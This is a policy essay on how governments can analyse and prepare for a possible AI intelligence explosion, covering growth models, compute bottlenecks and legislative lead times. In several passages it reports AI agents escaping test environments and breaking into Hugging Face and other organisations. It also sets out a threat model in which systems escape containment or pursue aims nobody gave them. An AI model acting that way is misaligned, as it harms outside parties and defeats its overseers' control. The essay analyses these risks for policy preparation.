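# How governments should analyse speculative AI risks such as an intelligence explosion

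## What an intelligence explosion is, and why governments find it hard to analyse

An intelligence explosion is a possible future in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and compress years of progress into months or less. Nobody has observed one, and researchers disagree about whether it can happen, how fast it would run and what would follow. Some of those who take it most seriously work at the companies trying to automate their own research. Governments still have to decide whether to prepare, and at what cost, using evidence that ordinary policy analysis handles badly.

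### Good's argument

The idea is much older than the technology. In 1951 Alan Turing thought that machines would probably outstrip human powers soon after they began to think, and by 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, was describing an "explosion" of machine design (Muehlhauser, 2012). Later writers cite the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

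Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good named this the "intelligence explosion" and called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit this condition. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), for example, ends the passage just before it. Good was still hopeful, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. However, Good (1962) had wanted only one, under United Nations control, because he feared that several would come into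 conflict.

The argument gives a reason to expect better machines to follow the first, but not to expect them quickly. Even if a machine can design its own successor, progress can still slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Much of the current theory tries to address the question of speed by estimating the returns to research effort, written r. Once AI research is fully automated, and if nothing else limits progress, it speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

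Good also thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. An official may reasonably trust similar forecasts less because of this. But his mistake does not refute his argument, which is about what would happen if such a machine were built and does not depend on when.

### Three terms that people confuse

The definition of *intelligence explosion* at the head of this section describes a process and follows Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The term has no precise boundary. Chan and colleagues leave an exact test for later work, and Davidson and colleagues set no minimum speed.

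*Superintelligence* means AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, because it was good only at chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect.

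*Singularity* is the oldest of the three terms and the loosest. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that von Neumann still had normal technical progress in mind. He tied the word instead to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, the point at which people would have to discard their existing models of the world. He listed AI as one route to it, along with computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement. Bostrom then used "singularity hypothesis" more narrowly, for the possibility that superintelligence emerges suddenly, perhaps within days. A word with this many senses is little use in a policy paper. Its most common sense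 is a point beyond which change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee, which no ministry can measure because it describes the limits of the forecaster.

The three do not necessarily occur together. AI progress could accelerate sharply and then run into physical limits before it produced a superintelligence. A superintelligence could also arrive after decades of steady work, without an explosion. Chan and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI becomes superhuman in mathematics or cyber operations long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Each case calls for different preparations, so a briefing that uses the terms interchangeably will mislead its reader about what to prepare for.

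Press coverage mostly uses the term *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), meaning AI that helps to make better AI, which then does the same. *Iron Makes Iron*, a 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that the term conflates the long-standing practice of using AI to improve AI with the far more dangerous step of letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. The essay calls for a worldwide legal ban on that step, and warns that general alarm about RSI could lead to bad rules against the ordinary practice.

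### How the feedback loop works

In AI research and development (AI R&D), people propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. *AI R&D automation* means that AI systems do this work. They start with parts of it, such as coding, then do more of it, and faster, as they improve. Because a developer can run copies of a system in parallel, each improvement in effect adds researchers to the staff. The larger staff produces better systems, which enlarge the staff again.

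The possible scale explains much of the concern. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work comparable to a researcher's day. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power would be equivalent to about 20 million researchers, and after allowing for large errors, Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate holds only if AI systems reach expert level and running them costs no more than it does today. The systems would also achieve far less than one would expect from 20 million researchers if they duplicated one another's work or had to wait for the same machines.

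Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so this kind of feedback is not new. But people still did most of the work on each new generation, and their numbers grew slowly. An intelligence explosion requires AI to do an ever larger share of that work. Several things could stop it: ideas that get harder to find, shortages of computing power or training data, tasks that AI cannot learn to do, and steps that extra researchers cannot speed up, such as long training runs.

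The loop can also run through different parts of the industry. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three versions, which differ in how long each round takes and where the activity would probably be concentrated.

| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Likely centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training methods at AI companies | About three months to train a leading model, much less to refine an existing one | Most likely the United States, with power concentrated among owners of AI chips and algorithms |
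| Chip design | Research at semiconductor companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring new technology into factories and build up a stock of chips | The United States with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories with robots, mining included | Years to build a new factory | A wider industrial base, possibly including China and the Gulf states |

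The software loop will probably come first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies already hold the data on how they do it. It is also the hardest loop to see from outside. A chip factory takes years to build and needs land, power and permits, whereas a better training method may leave no trace outside the company's servers. The loops would probably add to one another, with software still improving as AI began to speed up chip design. Evidence that software alone cannot sustain an explosion would be a reason to expect more warning, because the other loops are slower, but Davidson and colleagues think those loops could still produce one.

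### Speculative, improbable, unfounded

A risk is speculative when nobody has seen the event and the case for it rests on theory and on extrapolation from partial data. A speculative risk is not necessarily improbable, and an improbable event is not necessarily speculative. Winning a lottery, for example, is improbable but not speculative, because anyone can work out the odds. A claim is unfounded when nobody can give a good reason for it. The claim that an intelligence explosion could happen is not unfounded, because it describes a mechanism that critics can state and attack, and some measurements bear on parts of that mechanism. Experts disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is improbable.

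Officials can take "speculative" to mean "unlikely" and stop analysing the risk, or hear that experts cannot rule out an explosion and start planning as though experts expected one. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that there seemed to be no good ground for assigning a negligible probability to superintelligence within the lifetime of some people then alive. That claim does not justify assigning a high probability either.

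The risk is speculative mainly because it has no precedent. Vinge's best analogy was the rise of humans among the animals, which gives policy analysts very little to base calculations on. Economists have models of how research effort turns into progress, but Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested them against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an explosion would involve.

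Theory does not make up for the missing record, because the theorists disagree. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for researchers, forecasters and policy experts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past one another because they pictured research differently. Some expected each gain in productivity to contribute to the next, while others expected the gains to fizzle out. Some thought the tasks AI could not do would limit the pace of everything else. Another view was that research keeps generating new kinds of work that only people can do.

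New data may not settle this. The workshop report gives the example of AI models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can reply that the software tools around the model are to blame and that it will catch up quickly once they improve. Similarly, when AI automates another group of research tasks, a sceptic can answer that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Both replies are reasonable, so an analyst cannot simply wait for the next benchmark result to settle the disagreement.

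Much of the evidence that could help is private. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, and Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose. Even invited outsiders face limits. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of research acceleration at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) states that METR reported that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence on the grounds that it might help competitors.

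Governments also find it hard to decide when to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. An intelligence explosion is an extreme case, because conclusive data might not arrive until it is under way. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. If the acceleration takes months, a government that waits for proof before it starts drafting will finish too late. Chan and colleagues concede that early action also has drawbacks. It can delay medical and scientific benefits, and a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one.

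### Risk and deep uncertainty

Flood insurance shows what analysts can do when the past is a fair guide. An insurer has decades of river levels and claims for a district, from which it estimates how often water reaches a given height and how much the damage costs. Suppose a house has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding in any year, and a flood would do £100,000 of damage. The expected loss is £1,000 a year, and the insurer charges that plus its expenses and a margin. It may be wrong about any one house, but it insures thousands, and each year's claims help it correct the estimate. Two competent insurers with the same records will arrive at similar prices. This is ordinary risk, where the outcome is unknown but analysts broadly agree on the method and the odds. Climate change weakens the method, even for flood insurance, by making old records a poorer guide.

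*Deep uncertainty* exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and an intelligence explosion involves all three. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about models and held widely diverging views on the likelihood of extreme scenarios. People also differ about value. Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades but could, at the extreme, end in human extinction. Two officials who agreed on every probability might still disagree about how long a delay to those cures they would accept for a lower chance of catastrophe.

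An analyst can still multiply a probability by a loss, as the flood insurer does, but the result will mostly depend on whose probability was used. The insurer's errors can average out over many policies and be corrected by each year's claims, while an estimate for an intelligence explosion has neither check. Still, people who disagree about the odds can sometimes agree on what to do, and Toner and colleagues report broad agreement among the participants that explosion-like scenarios are possible and warrant some preparation now.

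### Why the question is live in late 2026

Until recently, an intelligence explosion was mostly a subject for theorists and novelists. Now companies measure the automation of their own research and publish some of the results. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI has said it aims to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic, in a filing ahead of its planned stock-market listing, told investors it might imminently meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Senior figures at the laboratories now sign public warnings, including the Chan paper, which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote. Governments take part too, and more than 30 countries and international organisations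 nominated experts to guide the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

No one has shown that an intelligence explosion is under way. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to treat the matter as urgent, write that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to trigger one, though they think newer systems are getting close. METR's study, which Anthropic commissioned, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. That is a large change, but fitting two years of progress into one is well short of fitting years of progress into months. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but said that this figure was substantially uncertain.

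Many researchers doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen at all. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop expected progress to level off with AI still below human performance in at least some key areas, and *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) makes the sceptical case for a general audience. Critics of the METR study, including some OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees speaking for themselves, objected to the redactions or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. The objection about spending matters more in the long run, because if money for chips is driving the gains, they should slow when the spending does. A software-driven explosion would have to keep accelerating without growth in that spending. To find out whether it could, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research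 budgets among staff, experiments and running AI systems.

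## Starting from the decision the government has to make

If a minister asks whether an intelligence explosion will happen, officials cannot answer in time to be useful. Experts may still disagree after another year's work, and during that year the minister will have to settle a budget, a bill or a negotiating position. Officials can help by starting with that decision and studying the scenario only as far as it affects the choice.

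Environmental regulators have faced the same problem. *Science and Decisions*, the National Academies' 2009 review of risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency, notes that regulators often have to decide before anyone can resolve the important uncertainties. Major assessments of some chemicals took the agency more than ten years, and its work on trichloroethylene, which researchers have linked to cancer, had been under way since the 1980s. The committee traced much of the delay in some assessments to long arguments over whether the data were good enough to replace standard assumptions. It recommended that the agency use risk assessment to compare options, and define those options before the assessment starts. Analysts of an intelligence explosion have far less data than toxicologists do, so their arguments could last even longer.

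Policy based on a forecast is also fragile, because anyone who rejects the forecast can reject the policy with it. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that analysis based on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep. If officials compare options instead, they can agree on a measure while disagreeing about the forecast. One official might put the chance of an intelligence explosion this decade at 2% and another at 40%, and both might still want companies to report how much of their research AI does. Probability still matters, but officials use it to judge whether an explosion is likely enough to justify a particular measure now, and a rough estimate may suffice for that.

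### What to fix before the analysis starts

Consider an invented ministry of technology in a country with two frontier AI companies and several large data centres. Its minister has six months to decide what to put in an AI bill, and parliament will probably not take up another for three years. The country and all its figures are illustrative. The minister has four options:

1. Wait. The ministry proposes no new law and follows published research and whatever companies disclose.
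2. Require reporting and audits. Companies must report how far AI has automated their research, and outside auditors check the reports.
3. Add a standby power. The bill includes the reporting and audits, and also lets a named authority pause specified training runs under conditions set in advance. Nothing stops on the day the law passes.
4. Cap development now. The law forbids training runs above a set size from the day it takes effect.

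Before comparing these, officials should be able to write six items on a single page.

| Item | What to establish | The ministry's answer (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The person or body whose approval puts the choice into effect | The minister, then cabinet and parliament |
| Powers held | What the decider can do today, and what needs new law | It can fund research and ask companies questions, but cannot compel answers or stop a training run |
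| Options | A short list that includes doing nothing | The four above |
| Deadline | The date after which the choice lapses or passes to someone else | Six months from now |
| What cannot be undone | Permanent losses from acting, and from failing to act | A cap might drive a company abroad for good, and nobody can recall a model that thieves have copied |
| What would change the choice | A finding that analysts could deliver before the deadline | Proof that inspectors cannot tell which training run to pause would rule out the standby power |

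Governments' powers over AI differ greatly between countries. A government with no frontier company on its territory has no frontier development to cap or pause at home, so its options are to prepare its own society and to press the governments that do have such companies. The deadline for a decision is usually set by a budget cycle, an election or a summit rather than by developments in AI, and an analysis that arrives a month late may go unused for years.

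The last item helps officials decide what to leave out. Before analysts study a question, someone should check whether any plausible answer would change which option the minister chooses. For example, the choice between an audit and a cap might depend on how quickly a company could move its training runs abroad. Whether superhuman AI systems would be conscious is a serious question, but no answer to it would help this minister choose. The National Academies committee applied a similar rule to uncertainty, holding that analysts should describe it in only as much detail as the decision needs.

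### Three kinds of measure

The ministry's options come from a longer list by Chan and colleagues, who urge policymakers to see what is happening inside AI companies, develop ways of steering or slowing an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. They propose several measures for each aim but give no lead times, warning only that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years. The lead times below are therefore rough estimates, guided by the EU's experience where a measure needs new law.

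| Purpose | Measure | Lead time | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Companies report standard indicators, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces | Months by agreement, two to five years by law | Easy to repeal |
| Seeing | Independent auditors work inside companies, or evaluate systems before the company uses them internally | As above, plus a year or more to recruit and vet staff | Easy to end, though auditors will have seen trade secrets |
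| Steering | Companies must meet safety conditions to continue, possibly including a limit on how far capabilities may rise in a given period | Two to five years, plus time to agree how to measure capability | A government can lift the conditions but cannot recover lost research time |
| Steering | An authority can pause particular research workloads in data centres | Two to five years for the law, with technical work alongside | A pause can end in days, but the power may outlast the government that created it |
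| Steering | Researchers build tools to verify that countries keep an agreement to pace AI progress | Several years, then negotiation | The money is gone, but nobody has to use the tools |
| Preparing | Officials write emergency plans for loss of control, mass job losses or an international crisis | Three to twelve months | Easy to revise |
| Preparing | Governments fund medical defences against AI-enabled biological attacks | Several years | The money is gone, but the defences may help against natural outbreaks |
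| Preparing | Legal and technical safeguards keep governments' own use of AI within the law | One to five years | Easy to amend, harder to introduce once officials depend on the systems |

The measures that let the government see inside companies would improve every later decision. Chan and colleagues want the reports to cover signs that an acceleration has begun, as well as questions that theorists dispute, such as whether shortages of computing power hold back progress. They model closer supervision on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks. But an auditor who sees an acceleration can only report it, so someone else needs the power to act on the report.

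Chan and colleagues concede that this power could lead to favouritism towards one company and delay useful research, though they quantify neither risk. Their measures for preparing society are part of their answer to abuse. Governments could publish key information about the AI systems they use, and citizens and civil society groups could have timely access to AI that can detect and contest unlawful conduct.

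Legislators can also write limits into the power. The ministry's bill could apply one threshold to all companies, require the authority to publish its reasons, allow an appeal, and end any pause after 60 days unless parliament renews it. Each limit makes abuse harder, but some also slow the power's use. If a company could continue its training run during a three-month appeal, the power would be useless in the scenario parliament passed it for. An unnecessary pause also delays some research for weeks, whereas an unnecessary cap delays it for as long as the cap stays in force.

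None of the ministry's four options belongs to the third group. Emergency plans need no new law, cost little and would be useful whichever option the minister chose, so the ministry can start on them without waiting for the bill.

### Lead time against warning time

*Lead time* is the time between deciding to adopt a measure and the measure taking effect. *Warning time* is the time between the first sign clear enough to act on and the point when the measure would come too late. If the lead time is longer than the warning time, a government that waits for the sign has in effect decided to do without the measure.

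Suppose the ministry needs three years to get from a draft bill to a trained audit team, and would have one year's warning. It would have to start two years before the warning sign appeared. Since it cannot know when that will be, it has to decide now whether to start. The standby power is an attempt to get round this problem. Parliament does the slow work of legislating early and leaves the costly step, the pause itself, until there is evidence for it. More generally, Chan and colleagues recommend making preparations in advance and activating them as evidence emerges.

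The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, provides a real example of lead time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) gives the dates up to the political agreement, and the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) gives the date of entry into force.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
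| December 2022 | The Council, which represents member states, adopts its negotiating position | 20 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position | 26 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach political agreement | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains enforcement powers over those providers | 63 |

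So the full route took five years and three months, not counting the policy papers that preceded the proposal from 2018 onwards. Lead times can also grow. *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025) reports that technical standards due in April 2025 were slipping into 2026. In May 2026, negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. That delay did not affect the powers over general-purpose models.

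Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months if AI research were fully automated, r stayed at the average of recent central estimates and no other bottleneck appeared. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If those 17 months had begun on the day of the EU's proposal, they would have ended in September 2022, before the Council had settled its negotiating position. If the pace had then stayed at ten times today's, the 46 months left before enforcement would have contained about 38 years of progress at today's pace.

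That comparison shows how far apart the two timetables could be, but it is not a prediction. The estimates of r cover three fields of AI research, and in two of them the plausible range extends below 1, where progress would fade. Progress might also hit physical limits long before it amounts to 38 years' worth. The warning time could be longer than 17 months, because automation may show up in company data well before it is complete. It could also be shorter if companies report late. The jump in automated research that Anthropic reported between March and August 2026 would fit entirely between two annual reports.

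The AI Act is also a poor guide to how fast a legislature can move, because it covers a huge range of products and 27 member states had a say in it. A short bill on a single power could pass much sooner, especially in an emergency. Yet starting early did not guarantee a law aimed at the right target, since the Council and Parliament had to add the chapter on general-purpose models after the Commission published its proposal.

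The Commission used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act soon after they took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to late August 2026, within a month of that point. A few months earlier, European officials had wanted to examine Mythos, an Anthropic model whose cyber capabilities worried them. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that a Commission spokesman could only say that the EU would secure access, if needed, after August. Creating the power had taken most of the lead time. This favours passing a standby power early, provided that its drafters can foresee what it will have to cover.

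The EU AI Act's enforcement powers mostly concern models on the market, whereas a software-driven intelligence explosion would begin with models that companies use internally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists access to models for evaluation, fines of up to 3% of global turnover, and requests that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

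The gap became visible after two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Act might never apply to an acceleration that stayed inside a company's servers.

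Even after an escape, enforcement takes time. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that in November the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the European Commission still lacked an overall view of the incidents and had learned of some from the press. By December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, the Commission was planning formal proceedings that might slip to January. Five months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the hack. That may be a normal pace for a careful regulator, but if AI progress were ten times faster, those five months would bring more than four years of progress at today's rate.

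MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that future AI could do part of the work of helping governments keep up, but that governments cannot always wait for it to handle these problems. They also expect hard-to-reverse decisions to arrive in rapid succession. A ministry with one AI policy team might then face several choices like this one in the same month.

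### How analysis fails at this step

Officials can analyse an intelligence explosion carefully and still produce nothing the minister can use, sometimes because their question is too broad. "What would an intelligence explosion mean for our country?" covers defence, employment, medicine and the constitution, and no finding would settle it. A small team could answer a narrower question, such as "Should this bill contain a power to pause training runs?", in six months, even if the answer is uncertain.

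Other reports have no identified user. Chan and colleagues address "policymakers", which suits a paper meant to alert many governments, but their proposals include work for legislators, regulators, diplomats and defence planners. An adviser who just forwards the list leaves the minister to work out which items the ministry has the power to carry out. Users may also disagree about what they are deciding. *Understanding Risk* (1996), an earlier report from the National Academies, points out that every attempt to inform a decision starts from a formulation of the problem, often an implicit one, and that an analysis built on one perspective will fail readers who hold another. The ministry's industry officials may think the bill is about competitiveness while its security officials think it is about sabotage and theft. If nobody raises this disagreement in the first week, it will emerge when the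 draft report circulates.

Officials also leave out options that they or their superiors dislike. A ministry that promotes the AI industry may never list the cap, and one that has just dealt with an escaped agent may refuse to consider waiting. Without waiting as a baseline, nobody can say what reporting would add, and without the cap, the standby power looks like the most extreme choice available. The National Academies committee found a similar problem in chemical regulation, where risk assessments often omit poorly studied substances, which then have no influence on the decision. An option left off the list has no influence either, and nobody collects evidence on whether it would work. The ministry therefore keeps both waiting and the cap on its list, although some of its officials think waiting is reckless and others think the cap is absurd.

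## Breaking the scenario into claims that can be checked

The statement "An intelligence explosion will cause a catastrophe" combines too many claims to check at once. Officials can separate these claims and identify which ones researchers can already test and which ones affect the minister's choice. The scenario ends in serious harm only if six claims are true.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
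|---|---|---|
| Automation: AI does most or all AI research | AI systems finish months-long research projects with little human help | Staff still have to choose the projects and repair the results |
| Acceleration: automated research makes progress faster and faster | Each gain in AI ability adds more research output than harder problems take away | New ideas demand more effort than better AI can supply |
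| No bottleneck stops it | Companies keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips | Teams with far more AI help but the same chips get no further |
| Superintelligence: the resulting systems far exceed people | Gains in AI research carry over to subjects where answers are hard to check | Systems excel at code and mathematics but not at strategy or laboratory science |
| Real power: the systems can act on the world | Institutions let AI run money, networks or weapons, or systems escape and take such access | People keep those decisions, and containment holds |
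| Serious harm follows | Systems pursue aims that nobody gave them, or people use them to seize power, and nobody can stop it | Operators correct failures in time, and defenders have equally strong tools |

Automation, acceleration and the absence of a decisive bottleneck would together amount to an intelligence explosion. Companies already measure automation, though unevenly, and economists have modelled acceleration and bottlenecks. Whether AI systems gain real power and do serious harm depends largely on what people decide, so no growth model can settle it.

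Superintelligence needs its own row because AI progress might accelerate in only some subjects. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answers and slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system might still turn narrow progress into broad progress, for example by discovering a way for models to learn from far less data.

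There is already evidence about how AI systems could gain power. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A law that covered only deliberate deployment would miss such break-ins. On harm, Chan and colleagues point out that defences can be slower than threats even when AI speeds up the design of both. A virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, ship and administer a vaccine. In cyber security, attack and defence could move at similar speeds.

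### Why r above 1 means acceleration

Chan and colleagues use a growth model that economists developed to study innovation. It follows two quantities: A, the quality of AI software, and E, the amount of research labour. Software quality improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, some of the extra effort is duplicated. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

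While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, Chan and colleagues assume that E rises in proportion to A, because software that runs twice as efficiently lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Substituting E = kA, where k is a constant, gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

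growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software quality doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. The growth rate therefore rises as the software improves if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, uses historical data from three areas of AI research to estimate r, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes the growth rate proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting level after about 8.5 doublings.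 If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates of training efficiency suggest, nine doublings take the roughly 17 months that Chan and colleagues estimate.

The answer depends a good deal on the inputs. In the table below, the first row comes from Chan and colleagues, and the others repeat their calculation with one assumption changed.

| Assumption | Time until progress is ten times faster |
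|---|---|
| Values used by Chan and colleagues | 17 months |
| r = 1.2, β unchanged | 31 months |
| r = 1.9, β unchanged | 9 months |
| λ = 1, r unchanged | 23 months |
| First doubling takes 6 months | 23 months |
| r = 0.9, β unchanged | Never: each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last |

There are reasons to take each of these changes seriously. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) both take λ to be at most 1. The six-month doubling time comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which takes the midpoint of estimates of about eight months for training language models and four for running them. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r have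 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21.

The historical data are also hard to interpret because computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If computing power stopped growing, r would therefore be lower than the historical data suggest. However, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, which makes their values for r too low. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published authors as a proxy for research labour, which could bias the result in either direction. They say the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

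An r below 1 would not rule out a dangerous burst of progress. Forethought expects full automation to multiply the research workforce so quickly that progress would jump whatever the value of r, which would affect only what happened after the jump. The 17-month calculation leaves this jump out because it starts from today's pace. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace jumped fivefold and r was 0.9. Although progress would slow throughout, software would still double ten times in about 13 months, compared with nearly four years at today's pace.

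### Bottlenecks

The growth model includes diminishing returns, as β, but leaves out the other frictions that could stop an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort. Some lines of improvement also reach a limit. If the low-level code that runs a model on its chips already works at half its possible efficiency, further research can at most double that efficiency. Forethought cites an analysis of algorithms of every kind, in which close to half of the classes saw almost no gain in efficiency over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

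The dispute about computing power is harder to settle. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If careful thought can make up for a shortage of experiments, automated researchers can keep making progress with the chips they have; otherwise, most of them will end up waiting for chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Extra labour can largely replace missing computing power when σ is above 1, but the scarcer input holds back the whole process when σ is below 1.

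Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used staff numbers, wages and chip rental prices to see how each company's mix of researchers and computing power changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. Their simpler model gave a σ of 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible. Their second model, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the leading models and so each need more computing power every year, gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

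The same 27 data points, each covering one company for one year, support opposite conclusions. Which one is right depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues find this unclear, because researchers can already extrapolate from very small models but may learn little that way about the largest ones.

The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI's research got a third as much computing power as training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The estimates of σ would not change if the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but they could if the true ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that such a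 change could make their second estimate badly wrong.

One reply to the computing objection is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so both inputs grow and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1. This works if experiments can stay the same size, but not if they have to match the size of the leading models, because companies will use the same efficiency gains to make those models larger.

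A bottleneck can also limit an acceleration without preventing it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which labour and computing power are mild complements, with σ at about 0.83. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. But a year of progress at today's pace would then take about 12 days. Officials who hear that computing power is a bottleneck should therefore ask how fast progress would be when the limit took hold.

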